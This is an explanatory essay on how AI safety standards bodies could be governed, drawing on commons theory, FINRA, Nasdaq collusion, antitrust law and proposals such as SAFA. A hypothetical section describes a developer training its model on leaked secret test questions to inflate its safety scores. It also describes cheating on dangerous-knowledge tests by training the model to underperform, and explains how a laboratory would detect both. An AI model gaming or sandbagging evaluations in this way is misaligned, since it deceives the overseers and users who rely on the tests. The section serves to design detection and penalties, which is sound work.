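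*The Rules of Standard Setting Organizations* (Chiao, Lerner and Tirole, 2005) tested the theory with data on nearly 60 standards bodies. As predicted, bodies that favoured sponsors demanded fewer concessions from them. The link was stronger in fields where sponsors had many bodies to choose from. The concessions mostly concerned patents, so the results are only indirect evidence about safety tests.

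The prediction can also change if a sponsor can adjust its price after the verdict. Alder might then prefer a very tough test, because passing would let it charge much more. The model also assumes that hospitals know how lenient each body is, which may be unrealistic in a new market with unfamiliar certificates. It covers the people who use a technology, but not bystanders. Hospitals may be content with a certificate that does nothing to protect people attacked with the help of the same AI model.

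FASB's levy works partly because the SEC recognises FASB's rules as "generally accepted", so a publicly traded US company that dislikes a rule can't switch to a more lenient board. A levy for AI standards without similar recognition would still fund a strict body, but developers could pay the levy and get their certificates elsewhere.

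## Commons governance after Elinor Ostrom

A levy like FASB's needs government backing. Elinor Ostrom, an American political scientist, studied farmers, fishers and herders who shared water, fish or grass and wrote their own rules for using it, with much less help from the state. A shared resource that its users govern in this way is a *commons*. Other researchers have since applied her work to technical standards and to AI.

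### What Ostrom found

The ecologist Garrett Hardin argued in 1968 that herders who share a pasture will destroy it. Each herder keeps all the profit from an extra animal but bears only part of the damage from overgrazing, so they all keep adding animals. Many readers concluded that only private owners or the state could protect shared resources.

In *Governing the Commons* (1990), Ostrom showed that many real pastures have rules, unlike the one Hardin had described. In the Swiss village of Törbel, a rule from 1517 barred anyone from sending more cows to the summer pasture than they could feed through the winter. The official who fined violators kept half of each fine, which gave him a reason to look for violations. Farmers around Valencia in Spain have shared irrigation canals for centuries, and they elect the officials of a weekly court that settles their disputes.

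Ostrom compared these survivors with commons that had failed, including some Turkish fisheries. She drew out eight *design principles* that the lasting ones tended to share. The principles describe what lasting arrangements had in common, and she warned against imposing the same detailed rules everywhere. An AI safety standards body could turn each one into a rule of its own:

| Ostrom's principle | A rule for an AI safety body |
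|---|---|
| Clear boundaries around the resource and its users | A public register lists who may run the secret test questions, on which models and until when |
| Rules that suit local conditions, with benefits in proportion to contributions | A developer pays to replace the questions that its tests use up |
| People affected by the rules can help change them | Developers, evaluators and groups at risk from AI all vote on the testing rules |
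| Monitors who answer to the users | A laboratory checks for leaked questions every quarter and reports to all voters |
| Penalties that start small and grow | A first leak costs a retest, and a fourth costs the certification mark |
| Quick, cheap ways to settle disputes | A panel rules on a disputed score within 14 days, free of charge |
| Governments accept the users' right to make rules | A regulator agrees in writing to leave the choice of questions to the body |
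| Larger systems work in nested layers | Hospitals write extra tests for medical models under a common set of secrecy rules |

### What runs out when the text is free

Grazing uses up the grass on a shared pasture, but copying a safety standard leaves no less of it for others. The scarce resource is the work of maintaining the standard. In *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence*, Garrido-Merchán (2026) points out that a neglected benchmark becomes contaminated as developers train models on its test data. Someone therefore has to keep writing new questions.

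Suppose the standards body that Alder, Birch and Cedar belong to has 900 secret test questions. Each test uses 100 of them, and the body retires a question after five uses, because by then too many people and servers have handled it. Each test therefore uses up the equivalent of 20 questions. If the body writes 300 new questions a year, it can run 15 tests a year indefinitely. If the companies run 24, they use up 480 questions a year, so the stock shrinks by 180 a year and runs out in five years.

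Each company has a reason to test too often. If a new question costs $1,000 to write, replacing the 20 questions used up by a test costs $20,000. When the three members split that bill equally, Alder pays about $6,700 for each of its own tests. It will run a practice test that is worth $10,000 to its engineers, even though the test costs the members $20,000 in total. Charging Alder the full amount would stop this.

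Reviewers' time is also limited, because few people can judge whether a biology test measures a dangerous ability. A member that submits 400 comments, each needing half an hour to review, uses 200 hours of their time with little effort of its own. The body could ask heavy commenters to lend reviewers in return, though it would have to exempt small charities that can't spare any.

A certification mark loses credibility when certifiers award it too leniently. If Cedar gets the mark for a model that doesn't deserve it, Cedar makes the extra sales, but when the model fails, customers also start to doubt Alder's and Birch's certificates.

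### Overuse and exclusion

Simcoe (2013) explains in *Governing the Anti-commons* that most technical standards have the opposite problem from a pasture. A standard like Bluetooth becomes more useful as more companies make compatible products, so the main danger is that someone keeps users out, not that too many people use it. The legal scholars Michael Heller and Rebecca Eisenberg had used *anti-commons* for a resource that goes underused because too many parties can each exclude others.

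Patents can have this effect even when no owner refuses a licence. Suppose device makers would buy 12 million licences for a free standard, and a million fewer for every dollar of royalties. One company that owned all the patents would charge $6, sell 6 million licences and earn $36 million. If two companies own the patents and set their royalties separately, each charges $4, for a total of $8. Sales fall to 4 million and the owners earn $32 million between them. With five owners, the total reaches $10, sales fall to 2 million and the owners earn $20 million. Each owner ignores how much its royalty reduces the others' sales, so both owners and users lose.

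Promises of royalty-free licences, like those C2PA's members make, prevent this. Companies that make certified Bluetooth products license the relevant patents to one another on similar terms.

Simcoe compared standards bodies with each of Ostrom's principles and concluded that they largely follow them. The principles about organisation and participation applied with little change, but those about access and enforcement had to be adapted because a standards body usually wants more users. He found two weak points. Many bodies ask for "reasonable" royalties without defining the term, which leaves the boundaries unclear. He also found it hard to identify any body with graduated penalties, perhaps because excluding a manufacturer from a compatibility standard also hurts everyone whose products connect to its devices. Simcoe disclosed paid consulting for Apple and Microsoft on related issues, which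 calls for some caution about his views on patents but matters less for the comparison with Ostrom.

An AI safety body has both problems. It should let anyone use its published criteria but strictly limit access to its secret questions and its mark. Withdrawing a safety mark also avoids the drawback Simcoe describes. A phone that drops out of the Bluetooth standard leaves other people's headsets with one fewer device to connect to. If an unsafe Cedar model loses its mark, however, Alder's and Birch's marks become more believable.

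Commons can also fail because too few users help to maintain them. Simcoe cites a count showing that only 71 of the 245 companies that used one Ethernet standard had sent anyone to the technical meetings. Large companies often fill the gap because they gain the most from a working standard. IBM reportedly spent $500 million on standards work in 2005. But companies that do most of the work also get most of the influence, so a safety body that relies on Alder's engineers to write its questions will get questions those engineers think are fair.

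### A map of AI commons

Garrido-Merchán has made the most thorough attempt so far to apply Ostrom's work to AI. He classifies institutions on a grid of 40 cells, and an institution can occupy several. One axis lists five layers of resources that people can share: data, computing power, models, knowledge and evaluation, and energy. The other lists eight functions, one for each of Ostrom's principles.

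The grid covers ten recurring types of institution. Common Voice, a collection of speech recordings from volunteers, is a shared dataset. The European Union's public supercomputers are a partial commons of computing power, since officials, not users, decide who gets time on them. An open collaboration of researchers trained BLOOM, a 2022 language model, on a French public supercomputer and released it under an open licence with conditions on use. Hospitals can train a shared model by exchanging updates to it while each keeps its own patient records.

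A safety standards body would belong mainly in the layer for knowledge and evaluation, alongside benchmarks and open software tools. Garrido-Merchán considers this layer good at attracting contributions and working through nested organisations, but weak at penalising people who take without giving. Graduated penalties are the least developed function across the grid, and many AI commons can only expel an offender or do nothing.

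His main claim is that a commons covering only one layer is fragile, because a company can regain control through a layer the community doesn't share. For example, developers can record secret test questions when the tests run on their own servers. A body that also shared computing power could run the models itself.

The evidence for this claim is thin. Ostrom's commons had lasted for generations, whereas most of the AI projects are only a few years old, so nobody yet knows which will last. Garrido-Merchán rated the maturity of each cell on his own judgement and calls the result "a map, not a measurement". His definition of a commons is also broad. It requires a defined community that shares a resource under its own rules, so six AI developers who pooled their test questions and admitted nobody else would arguably qualify.

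### How well the principles hold up

The evidence from natural resources is much better. *A Review of Design Principles for Community-based Natural Resource Management* (Cox, Arnold and Villamayor Tomás, 2010) scored 91 studies, mostly of forests, irrigation, fisheries and pastures, on how well they supported the principles. On a scale from 1 (highly unsupportive) to 5 (highly supportive), the average was 3.73. Nine studies that argued mainly from theory averaged only 2.33. Much of the criticism was therefore abstract.

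They also coded 77 individual cases for whether the community had managed its resource successfully and which principles it had followed. Many cases gave no information on some principles, so the totals differ:

| Principle | Followed it and succeeded | Followed it and failed | Did not follow it but succeeded | Did not follow it and failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitors answer to the users | 27 | 1 | 2 | 8 |
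| Users can help change the rules | 20 | 7 | 6 | 16 |
| Penalties start small and grow | 13 | 7 | 4 | 12 |
| Nested layers | 27 | 13 | 4 | 7 |

The principle of accountable monitors has the strongest record, with 35 cases for it and 3 against. Two forests in Nepal suggest why. In one, local households paid two guards and supervised their work. In the other, local authorities paid the guards and the users did not help supervise them. By the end of the study, people there were starting to take too much wood. The principle of nested layers has the weakest record, with 34 cases for it and 17 against.

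These numbers can't prove that the principles cause success. A study of 95 Indian forests found that those with guards were in worse condition, apparently because villagers hired guards once a forest was already degraded. Cox and colleagues also worked at Ostrom's university, and Resilience Alliance's *Revisiting Ostrom's Design principles for community-based Natural Resource Management* notes that she recommended their review in a talk. But to reduce bias, they had two people score each study and used the lower score when the two disagreed.

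Some critics accept the principles but doubt that communities follow them. A village can have an assembly where everyone may speak while a few powerful families make the decisions. Shaw and Hill (2014), in *Laboratories of Oligarchy?*, looked for something similar in wikis, websites that their readers can edit. They were testing the "iron law of oligarchy", the sociologist Robert Michels's claim that a small group of early leaders takes control of an organisation as it grows and then starts to serve its own interests.

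Shaw and Hill analysed every edit made from 2004 to April 2010 on 683 of the largest wikis hosted by the company Wikia. The odds that a wiki appointed a new administrator fell by 19% each time its number of registered contributors grew about 2.7-fold. As wikis grew, administrators also did more of the administrative work and undid more of experienced editors' changes.

An administrator who undoes a change may be correcting a mistake, so not all of this is evidence of self-interest. Some wikis also stayed more democratic than others, for reasons that Shaw and Hill couldn't explain. *Deconstructing written rules and hierarchy in peer produced software communities* (2022) described it as still unclear whether open-source software projects develop the same kind of hierarchy. But an open standards project resembles a wiki more than a fishery, since its contributors are scattered and its product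 is a text. A new AI body would be wise to set term limits for its maintainers and monitors at the start, because later it would need the votes of the people it wanted to replace.

### When a member trains on the test questions

A hypothetical breach of the rules shows how monitoring and graduated penalties could work together. Suppose a university keeps the body's 900 secret questions and an independent laboratory runs the tests. Cedar's servers record 200 of the questions during two tests, and an engineer later adds them to the training data for Cedar's next model.

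The laboratory detects the problem because it routinely gives each new model some old questions and some that no developer has seen. Cedar's model gives safe answers to 90% of the 200 old questions but only 70% of 200 new ones. Chance alone would produce a gap that large less than once in a million tests. Alder's and Birch's models drop only from 80% to 78%, so harder questions are unlikely to explain Cedar's result. When the laboratory then gives Cedar's model the first half of several old questions, the model completes them word for word.

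On a test of dangerous knowledge, the laboratory would look for the reverse pattern, because a developer wants a low score and one that cheated would train the model to get the old questions wrong.

The laboratory shouldn't also judge the case, because it has its own reputation to protect. A panel of three decides within 14 days: a university statistician, someone nominated by groups at risk from AI, and an engineer drawn by lot from the other member companies. The engineer may want to hurt a rival or go easy on Cedar because their own employer has done the same thing, but can't decide the case alone. Cedar can appeal once to an outside arbitrator.

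| Breach within five years | Penalty |
|---|---|
| First | Cedar pays $200,000 to replace the 200 questions, and takes a new test before it can use the mark |
| Second | The body also publishes the breach, and Cedar pays for an outside inspection of its training data |
| Third | Cedar loses its vote for a year, and the model can't carry the mark for six months |
| Fourth | Cedar loses the mark on all its models for two years, along with its access to the questions |

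The first penalty is mild because test questions can get into training data by accident, and a company that expects a harsh penalty will hide its mistakes. The body is also more likely to impose a small penalty on a member whose fees it needs. In the Japanese mountain villages that Ostrom described, a patrolman who caught someone breaking the rules might settle for cash or some sake, but the village could banish a persistent offender.

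This approach works less well against deliberate cheating. Suppose cheating would save Cedar from a ten-week delay that would cost it $50 million. If the laboratory catches four cheats in five, Cedar has a one-in-five chance of keeping that money, worth $10 million on average, and a four-in-five chance of paying a $200,000 penalty. The penalty would have to exceed $12.5 million to make cheating unprofitable on average. The panel therefore needs the power to go straight to the fourth penalty when it finds that a company cheated on purpose. Even that penalty will deter Cedar only if its customers insist on the mark.

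Records from several centuries of commons suggest that graduated penalties mattered less than Ostrom thought, and that commoners used them mainly against immediate threats to the resource. A standards body could likewise use graduated penalties to protect the questions and the mark, and leave minor matters such as late comments to the chair.

### Users who can leave

The farmers Ostrom studied depended on the canal they shared. If they ruined it, their own crops died, and they couldn't move their fields elsewhere. Cedar, by contrast, can leave a standards body at any time, and if someone uses its model to build a weapon, most of the victims will have no connection to Cedar.

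Ostrom restricted her analysis in *Governing the Commons* to users who had no power over the market for what they sold and whose actions did not significantly affect the environment of people outside the commons. Large AI developers meet neither condition.

The difference affects even the best-supported principle, that monitors should answer to the users. In the Nepalese forest, the households that used the wood paid the guards, and it worked. They wanted strict guards because they all lost out if a neighbour took too much. In Gujarat, the factories that caused the pollution paid the auditors, and many auditors lied for them. Other people breathed the smoke, so the factories wanted lenient auditors. Alder, Birch and Cedar are like the households when one of them steals test questions, since the other two lose sales. But when they agree on a threshold of 15 units, which spares all three from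 testing, they are in the same position as the factories. Ostrom's principles could therefore help to keep an AI body neutral between its members while doing little to keep it independent of them.

One reply is to count the people at risk as users of the commons too. They depend on the mark's credibility and can't easily escape the consequences if it fails. Patient groups, unions and consumer organisations could choose some of the monitors and fill a chamber of their own, which would let them block a threshold of 15 units. They still couldn't stop the companies from leaving. Simcoe notes that a rival standards body is cheap to set up, so dissatisfied companies may easily start one.

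Nested governance makes leaving less attractive. Suppose the general body sets a minimum standard, while associations of hospitals, banks and schools can each demand more for the systems they buy. If the general body raises its threshold to 15 units, the hospitals can still require a test for every model above 6. Birch and Cedar then have to test any such model they want to sell to hospitals, whether or not they belong to the general body. They will probably sell the same model to everyone else, so other customers benefit too. The hospitals all need to keep to their requirement, though, because having more bodies also gives companies more places to look for a lenient certificate.

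Garrido-Merchán also recommends nested layers for AI, but this principle has the weakest support in Cox and colleagues' review. The layers in this example also depend on buyers. A hospital can refuse to buy an untested model, but people whom an attacker harms with that model have no purchases to withhold, even if they have a representative on the standards body.

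## Government oversight and competition law

A public authority can act for people who buy nothing from the companies and so cannot pressure them by withholding purchases. It can also make membership in a standards body a condition of doing business, so that companies cannot leave a body they dislike.

Outside authority usually takes one or more of these forms:

- Approval: an agency must agree to the body's rules before they take effect, so it could refuse a threshold of 15 units even if Alder, Birch and Cedar all voted for it.
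- Removal: an agency can dismiss a director who abuses the position or neglects the job.
- Recognition: the law gives the body's standards official weight, and officials can take that weight away. The SEC threatened FASB with this in 1996.
- Liability: a court can order the body to pay people it has harmed.

An injured company can go to court without waiting for a regulator. The other powers only work if officials choose to use them.

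### FINRA

In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, proposed an AI body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). FINRA is a nonprofit that oversees more than 3,000 American brokerage firms. The firms fund it and the SEC supervises it (Deutscher, *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis calls for creation of AI standards body*, 2026). FINRA writes and enforces rules, licenses brokers, watches trading for manipulation and settles disputes (Constellation Research, *Is a FINRA-ish group the answer for frontier AI standards?*, 2026).

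FINRA's bylaws require public governors to outnumber the ten industry governors on its board. Small firms elect three of the industry governors, medium-sized firms elect one, and large firms elect three. The board fills the other three industry seats from particular lines of business. It also chooses the public governors, who may not have significant business ties to brokers. Large firms therefore can't outvote everyone else, but the board may choose public governors who tend to agree with it.

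FINRA must file its rule changes with the SEC, which publishes them for comment and decides whether they are consistent with securities law. Some routine changes take effect at once, but the SEC can suspend them within 60 days. It can also rewrite or delete a FINRA rule on its own initiative. If FINRA fails to enforce the law, the SEC can limit its activities, revoke its registration, or remove a director who wilfully broke the rules or neglected to enforce them without good reason.

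FINRA can fine, suspend or expel a firm, or bar an individual from the industry. A firm can appeal within FINRA, then to the SEC and finally to a federal court. Expulsion is a serious threat because federal law requires nearly every firm that trades securities for the public to belong to a registered association. FINRA is the only one, so firms can't switch to a more lenient association.

### Is FINRA strict enough?

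FINRA's critics say it is too gentle with the firms that fund it. Kahn (2026), in *A FINRA for AI?*, cites repeated complaints of this kind from Senator Elizabeth Warren. FINRA's former enforcement chief, Brad Bennett, has said that some large brokerages find it cheaper to pay an occasional fine than to comply. In 2021, FINRA imposed its largest penalty up to that point, about $70 million, on the trading app Robinhood, which had revenue of about $1.8 billion that year.

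FINRA also gained the power to label high-risk firms "restricted" as a warning to investors. According to SLCG Economic Consulting, FINRA did not use the label in the first year, although SLCG identified at least 13 firms that deserved it. SLCG advises law firms that specialise in securities litigation, so it isn't neutral, but it used public records that others can check.

Mark Egan, Gregor Matvos and Amit Seru found in *The Market for Financial Adviser Misconduct* (2019) that about 7% of advisers in FINRA's database had a record of misconduct. These advisers were five times as likely as the average adviser to commit new misconduct. Around half of advisers lost their jobs after misconduct, but 44% of those found work in the industry again within a year. The study can't show how a government agency would have done in FINRA's place. The study was possible only because FINRA makes advisers'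 records public, which is a point in FINRA's favour.

Investors can rarely use the courts to make FINRA stricter. Judges have given it absolute immunity from damages claims over its regulatory work, reasoning that it does a government's job. People who lose money because FINRA ignored a dishonest broker can sue the broker but not FINRA. If an AI body had similar immunity, its strictness would depend heavily on how closely its supervising agency watched it.

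American courts also limit the power a private regulator can exercise alone. In 2022 a federal appeals court struck down a law that let a private authority write safety rules for horse racing, because the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) could reject the rules but couldn't change them. Congress then gave the FTC that power. In 2024 another appeals court stopped FINRA, the private regulator for brokerages, from expelling Alpine Securities before the Securities and Exchange Commission had reviewed the decision. A compulsory AI body would probably need a supervising agency with real control over its rules and its harshest penalties.

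### How the dealers ran NASD

The National Association of Securities Dealers (NASD), FINRA's predecessor, shows how a regulator can fail the public even under SEC supervision. It regulated dealers and also owned Nasdaq, the stock market where many of them traded.

A Nasdaq dealer quoted one price at which it would buy a share and a higher price at which it would sell, and kept the difference, called the spread. Dealers quoted prices in eighths of a dollar, so competition should often have pushed the spread down to 12.5 cents.

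William Christie and Paul Schultz examined the quotes for 100 heavily traded Nasdaq stocks in *Why Do NASDAQ Market Makers Avoid Odd-Eighth Quotes?* (1994). For 70 of them, including Apple, dealers almost never used odd eighths, such as $20⅛ or $20⅜. If all of a stock's dealers quote only in quarters, the smallest possible spread is 25 cents. An investor who bought and later sold 1,000 shares would then pay at least $250 in spreads instead of $125.

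Comparable stocks on other exchanges traded at the full range of eighths, and differences in trading volume and risk couldn't explain the gap. Christie and Schultz asked whether the dealers were tacitly colluding. Other economists, including Merton Miller, replied that traders in many markets prefer round numbers. But when newspapers reported the findings in May 1994, dealers in Microsoft, Cisco and Amgen began using odd eighths almost overnight, and average spreads in those stocks fell by nearly half. A mere preference for round numbers would be unlikely to disappear so suddenly.

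The SEC's own report, published in August 1996, found that dealers had followed a pricing convention and had harassed or refused to trade with those who broke it. The dealers had gained undue influence over NASD, which had seen signs of the convention since 1990 and had done little. NASD had put much more effort into pursuing firms whose customers used an automated system to profit from dealers' slow price changes.

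NASD settled without admitting or denying the findings. It agreed to spend an extra $100 million on enforcement over five years and to give at least half the seats on its boards to people outside the industry. It had already moved regulation into a separate subsidiary, on the advice of a committee led by former senator Warren Rudman. NASD began selling Nasdaq in 2000 and merged with the New York Stock Exchange's regulatory arm in 2007 to form FINRA.

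Competition law led to much larger payments. The Justice Department sued 24 dealers, who agreed to record some of their traders' calls. Investors also sued, and 37 dealers paid about $1 billion to settle.

The SEC already had power over NASD's rules at the time, but the dealers had never put their convention into a rule, so the SEC had nothing to reject. Two academics discovered the convention because they could get the dealers' quotes. If an AI standards body kept its test results confidential, outsiders could not check them for a similar pattern.

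### What Hassabis proposed

In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, Hassabis called for a federally overseen body that would test the most capable models. A model would count as "frontier" if it scored above a threshold on benchmarks that the body chose and updated. Models below the threshold, such as those from most start-ups and universities, would be exempt. Industry would provide most of the money, and the board would include independent technical experts and representatives of open-source developers.

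At first, developers would voluntarily submit models for review "up to 30 days before release". Kahn describes this as at least 30 days, but Hassabis's wording sets a maximum, so a developer could comply by submitting a model a week before launch. Once the tests had proved reliable, a frontier model would have to pass them before anyone could deploy it in the United States, wherever it was made and whether or not it was open.

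The body would at first develop its tests with the developers' help, but Hassabis wants it to build enough expertise to write its own secret tests later. He also suggests it could coordinate a slowdown among the leading developers if the danger became serious enough.

Hassabis leaves out much of what makes FINRA hard to capture. He doesn't say how many board members would come from outside the industry, who would appoint them, or which agency could reject the body's rules. Kahn summarises Bloomberg's reporting that the Trump administration considered putting such a body under the SEC. The SEC's power to supervise private regulators comes from securities law, so the agency would probably need new legislation to enforce AI tests.

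### The Standards Authority for Frontier AI

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have since turned Hassabis's idea into a plan, though news reports disagree about how official it is. OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working with the other two on a standards body, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body* reported that the talks began before Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly called for coordination on 12 September.

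OpenAI has acknowledged the project, but nobody has formally launched the organisation. Its name and timetable are less well supported, since they come from unnamed people who told The Information that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic hoped to launch the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA) by early 2027. The three companies did not immediately respond to questions about it, according to Asianet Newsable's *GOOGL, OpenAI, Anthropic Are Reportedly Building Their Own AI Safety Watchdog*. In *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, Stan (2026) called the name tentative and noted that her publication had not verified the report.

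SAFA would set guidelines for reporting safety incidents, support outside organisations that test models before release, and spell out how developers should carry out their voluntary promises. It would also decide who is qualified to audit developers. The working group hasn't agreed on whether SAFA should run tests itself. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation already runs some tests, but part of the group thinks the Center has too few resources.

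The power to approve auditors could matter as much as the tests. AI developers who controlled the list of approved auditors could get audits as lenient as those Gujarat's factories paid for, without discussing a particular report with an auditor.

The three companies originally wanted federal oversight. The White House drafted an executive order but dropped the effort after Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and Nvidia's Jensen Huang publicly opposed it, according to 李. The White House then told the companies to reach agreement within the industry first. Some of their representatives still hope for a formal relationship with the government later.

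| | FINRA | Hassabis's proposal | SAFA, as reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can reject its rules | The SEC | A federal overseer, not named | Nobody outside the industry |
| Board | More public than industry governors | Includes independent experts; proportions not given | Not settled |
| Membership | Compulsory | Voluntary at first | Not settled |
| Strongest penalty | Expulsion from the industry | Eventually, no US deployment for a model that fails | Not set out |

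### Supporters, critics and the "cartel"

Hassabis's proposal quickly won support from Microsoft's Satya Nadella and Block's Jack Dorsey, while Sam Altman of OpenAI called it "thoughtful". David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, preferred it to direct government regulation. The practical case for it is strong because developers have the specialists and computing power that testing requires, and a private body can hire staff and revise its tests faster than most agencies. A voluntary scheme can also start before Congress agrees on a law. Kahn doubts that FINRA is the best model but thinks it may be the closest thing to regulation that the current administration will accept.

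Other supporters of regulation want the government in charge. Amodei called for an agency like the Federal Aviation Administration that could block a dangerous model from its first day, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio accepted the pragmatic argument for starting with voluntary rules but asked for a precise plan to make them mandatory and for independent audits of companies' compliance. Without such a plan, a temporary scheme can become a reason not to pass a law. Someone who had worked with the Frontier Model Forum told The Information that companies and policymakers sometimes create a new institution mainly to respond to public worry, according to 李.

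Aidan Gomez, the chief executive of the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the big American developers of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. He said he did not dispute the need for guardrails, only who writes them and whose interests they protect. Cohere competes with all three companies, so it has its own reasons to object. But some people in the industry share his worry that SAFA could become a barrier to entry, especially for open-source developers, who have little say in its standards.

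Hassabis's exemption for weaker models partly answers Gomez, since it puts most of the early cost on the largest companies. It is less helpful to a company that is about to catch up with them, which would have to pass tests its established rivals had helped design. Large customers might also refuse to buy a model without SAFA's approval, even if SAFA had never asked to test it.

In law, a cartel is an agreement between competitors to limit competition, for example by fixing prices or restricting what they sell. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American competition statute, prohibits such agreements. Most joint work on standards is legal because common standards usually help buyers, but courts have punished standards bodies and their members for abusing standard-setting.

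### The boiler code and Hydrolevel

In *American Society of Mechanical Engineers v. Hydrolevel* (1982), the US Supreme Court held a nonprofit standards body liable for the actions of two of its volunteers. The society (ASME) publishes a boiler safety code that most American states had adopted as law.

McDonnell & Miller dominated the market for devices that shut off a boiler's fuel when the water runs low. Hydrolevel sold a rival device with a time delay, and in 1971 it won over one of McDonnell & Miller's important customers. John James, a vice president of McDonnell & Miller, was also vice-chairman of the subcommittee responsible for that part of ASME's boiler code. He and his colleagues met the subcommittee's chairman, T. R. Hardin, and planned a letter asking ASME whether a device with a time delay met the code.

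ASME's staff passed the letter to Hardin, who wrote the answer. The answer went out on ASME's letterhead and implied that such a device could be dangerous. McDonnell & Miller's sales staff then used it to tell customers that Hydrolevel's product broke the code. Hydrolevel lost business and eventually closed.

ASME argued that the men had acted for McDonnell & Miller's benefit, not for ASME's, and that it had never approved their scheme. The Court ruled against ASME, six to three, because the men had used the authority ASME gave them. The justices reasoned that ASME was best placed to prevent such abuse, and would try harder if it had to pay. A jury had awarded $3.3 million in damages, which competition law triples, but an appeals court ordered a new trial on the amount.

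The Hydrolevel ruling gives a standards body a strong reason to check who answers questions about its standards. An AI body could require a second reviewer from another company and publish every official interpretation. But Hydrolevel could sue only because it was a competitor that had lost sales. Someone harmed by a boiler that ASME had wrongly approved could not have sued on that basis under competition law. The Court's later decision against Allied Tube also protected a manufacturer from its rivals. These cases do much more to keep standards bodies neutral between companies than to keep them independent of the industry.

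### What the 2004 act protects

The Standards Development Organization Advancement Act of 2004 reduced the antitrust risk for standards bodies. Courts must weigh the benefits of a body's standards work against its harm to competition, and can't condemn the work automatically. A body that notifies the Justice Department and the FTC within 90 days of starting a project also pays only actual damages if it loses an antitrust suit. In a case like Hydrolevel's, it would pay $3.3 million instead of $9.9 million.

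The act protects a standards body but not the companies that take part in it, and it doesn't cover agreements to fix prices or divide up customers. To qualify, a body must develop voluntary consensus standards through an open process with a balance of interests, due process and appeals. SAFA would struggle to meet that definition if Google, OpenAI and Anthropic wrote its standards among themselves, so the act gives SAFA's founders a modest financial reason to let outsiders in.

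### Agreements to slow down

A joint slowdown is legally riskier than a joint test. When competitors agree to produce less, courts normally treat the agreement as illegal without asking whether it did any good. A promise by Alder, Birch and Cedar to release no new models before June could look like such an agreement, even if all three feared an accident.

A safety motive may not protect a standards body's rules from antitrust law. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the society's ethics code barred engineers from competing on price. The society argued that low bids would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court said that defendants can't justify such a rule by claiming that competition itself is harmful, and that they should take that argument to Congress.

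Companies can also use joint technical work to avoid making their products safer. In 2021 the European Commission fined BMW and Volkswagen €875 million for colluding with Daimler over systems that clean diesel exhaust. The carmakers could clean exhaust better than the law required, but had agreed not to compete on doing so. Daimler wasn't fined because it had reported the cartel. By the same reasoning, AI developers may agree on a minimum safety test, but shouldn't agree that none of them will go beyond it.

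| What Alder, Birch and Cedar do | Likely treatment under US competition law |
|---|---|
| Publish a common test and decide separately what to do with the results | Usually low risk |
| Let an independent laboratory refuse a safety mark to models that fail | Courts weigh the benefits against the harm to competition |
| Agree that nobody will release a model before June | High risk, as a limit on output |
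| Jointly ask Congress to impose a delay | Generally protected as petitioning the government |
| Obey a delay that Congress has imposed | Lawful, because a statute requires it |

Informal encouragement from officials doesn't make an agreement legal. In 1940 the Supreme Court rejected oil companies' argument that the government had known about and tacitly approved their scheme to prop up petrol prices. Developers can ask the Justice Department in advance whether it intends to challenge a plan, but a favourable answer doesn't stop a private company from suing.

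Formal supervision can provide much stronger protection from competition law. In *Gordon v. New York Stock Exchange* (1975), the Supreme Court held that competition law didn't apply to the fixed commissions that brokers had charged for decades, because Congress had put the SEC in charge of them. The SEC had just abolished fixed commissions, but investors couldn't recover what they had overpaid. An agency that supervised an AI slowdown could make it lawful, but a weak agency could also legalize an arrangement that mostly protected the largest developers.

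A state can also shield an industry-run body from antitrust law, but only if it actively supervises that body. Practising dentists held most of the seats on North Carolina's dental board, which ordered non-dentists to stop whitening teeth. In 2015 the Supreme Court ruled that the board had no immunity because the state hadn't actively supervised it.

### California and the White House

SB 813 and AB 1405, California's new laws on AI verifiers and auditors, leave the testing to private organisations but give the state a role in deciding who may do it. AB 1405 sets standards for auditors' independence, transparency and integrity. SAFA's plan to qualify auditors would instead let developers decide who may do the testing.

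The approach resembles a proposal in *Regulatory Markets* (2023) by Gillian Hadfield, a law and AI scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. Governments would set the results that AI companies must achieve and license private regulators to ensure they do. Companies would choose among these regulators, which should encourage efficient methods but would also give companies a reason to pick the most lenient one. The government would need to check the results and withdraw licences from regulators that failed to ensure them.

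Hadfield was also among the experts who advised Governor Gavin Newsom on the recommendations of 18 November 2026. The experts proposed that the state set baseline standards and, according to Random Lengths News, that models be tested independently throughout their training, development and use. Developers would have to prepare verified plans for shutting their models down, and the state could order a shutdown in an emergency. The state could also cap the use of AI to design more advanced AI without human input.

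These powers would go well beyond FINRA's model, because officials could act against a developer directly. But they are only recommendations, and Newsom leaves office in January 2027, so the legislature and his successor will decide whether to make them law. Congress has tried to override state AI laws before and could try again.

The federal government has chosen to rely on AI companies' promises rather than on enforcement powers. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* describes the accord that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed in September 2026. The companies promised internal controls to monitor their models, outside assessments, and a committee of independent directors to review progress. President Trump called the accord "morally binding", but the White House announced no way to enforce it.

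On 3 December the White House and the companies set deadlines, Reuters reported. Each company committed to having minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027, and "will aim" to have its independent board committee meet by then. Journalists can check whether the companies meet these deadlines. If a company publicly and falsely claimed to have met a standard, the FTC could in principle treat the claim as deceptive, though Trump left the FTC off his list of agencies that would deal with misuse of AI.

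Australia has chosen a public regulator. Its government announced on 10 November 2026 that it would require frontier developers to allow independent evaluations and report incidents quickly, with "significant penalties" for those who don't, according to Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026). The government hasn't yet published a draft law or said which models the law would cover.

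### Taking votes away from companies in Europe

The European Union has used its power to recognize standards bodies to change who votes in an existing one. Companies can join the European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI) directly, and larger companies have more votes. In 2022 the European Commission complained that this gave some corporate interests too much say over standards that support EU law.

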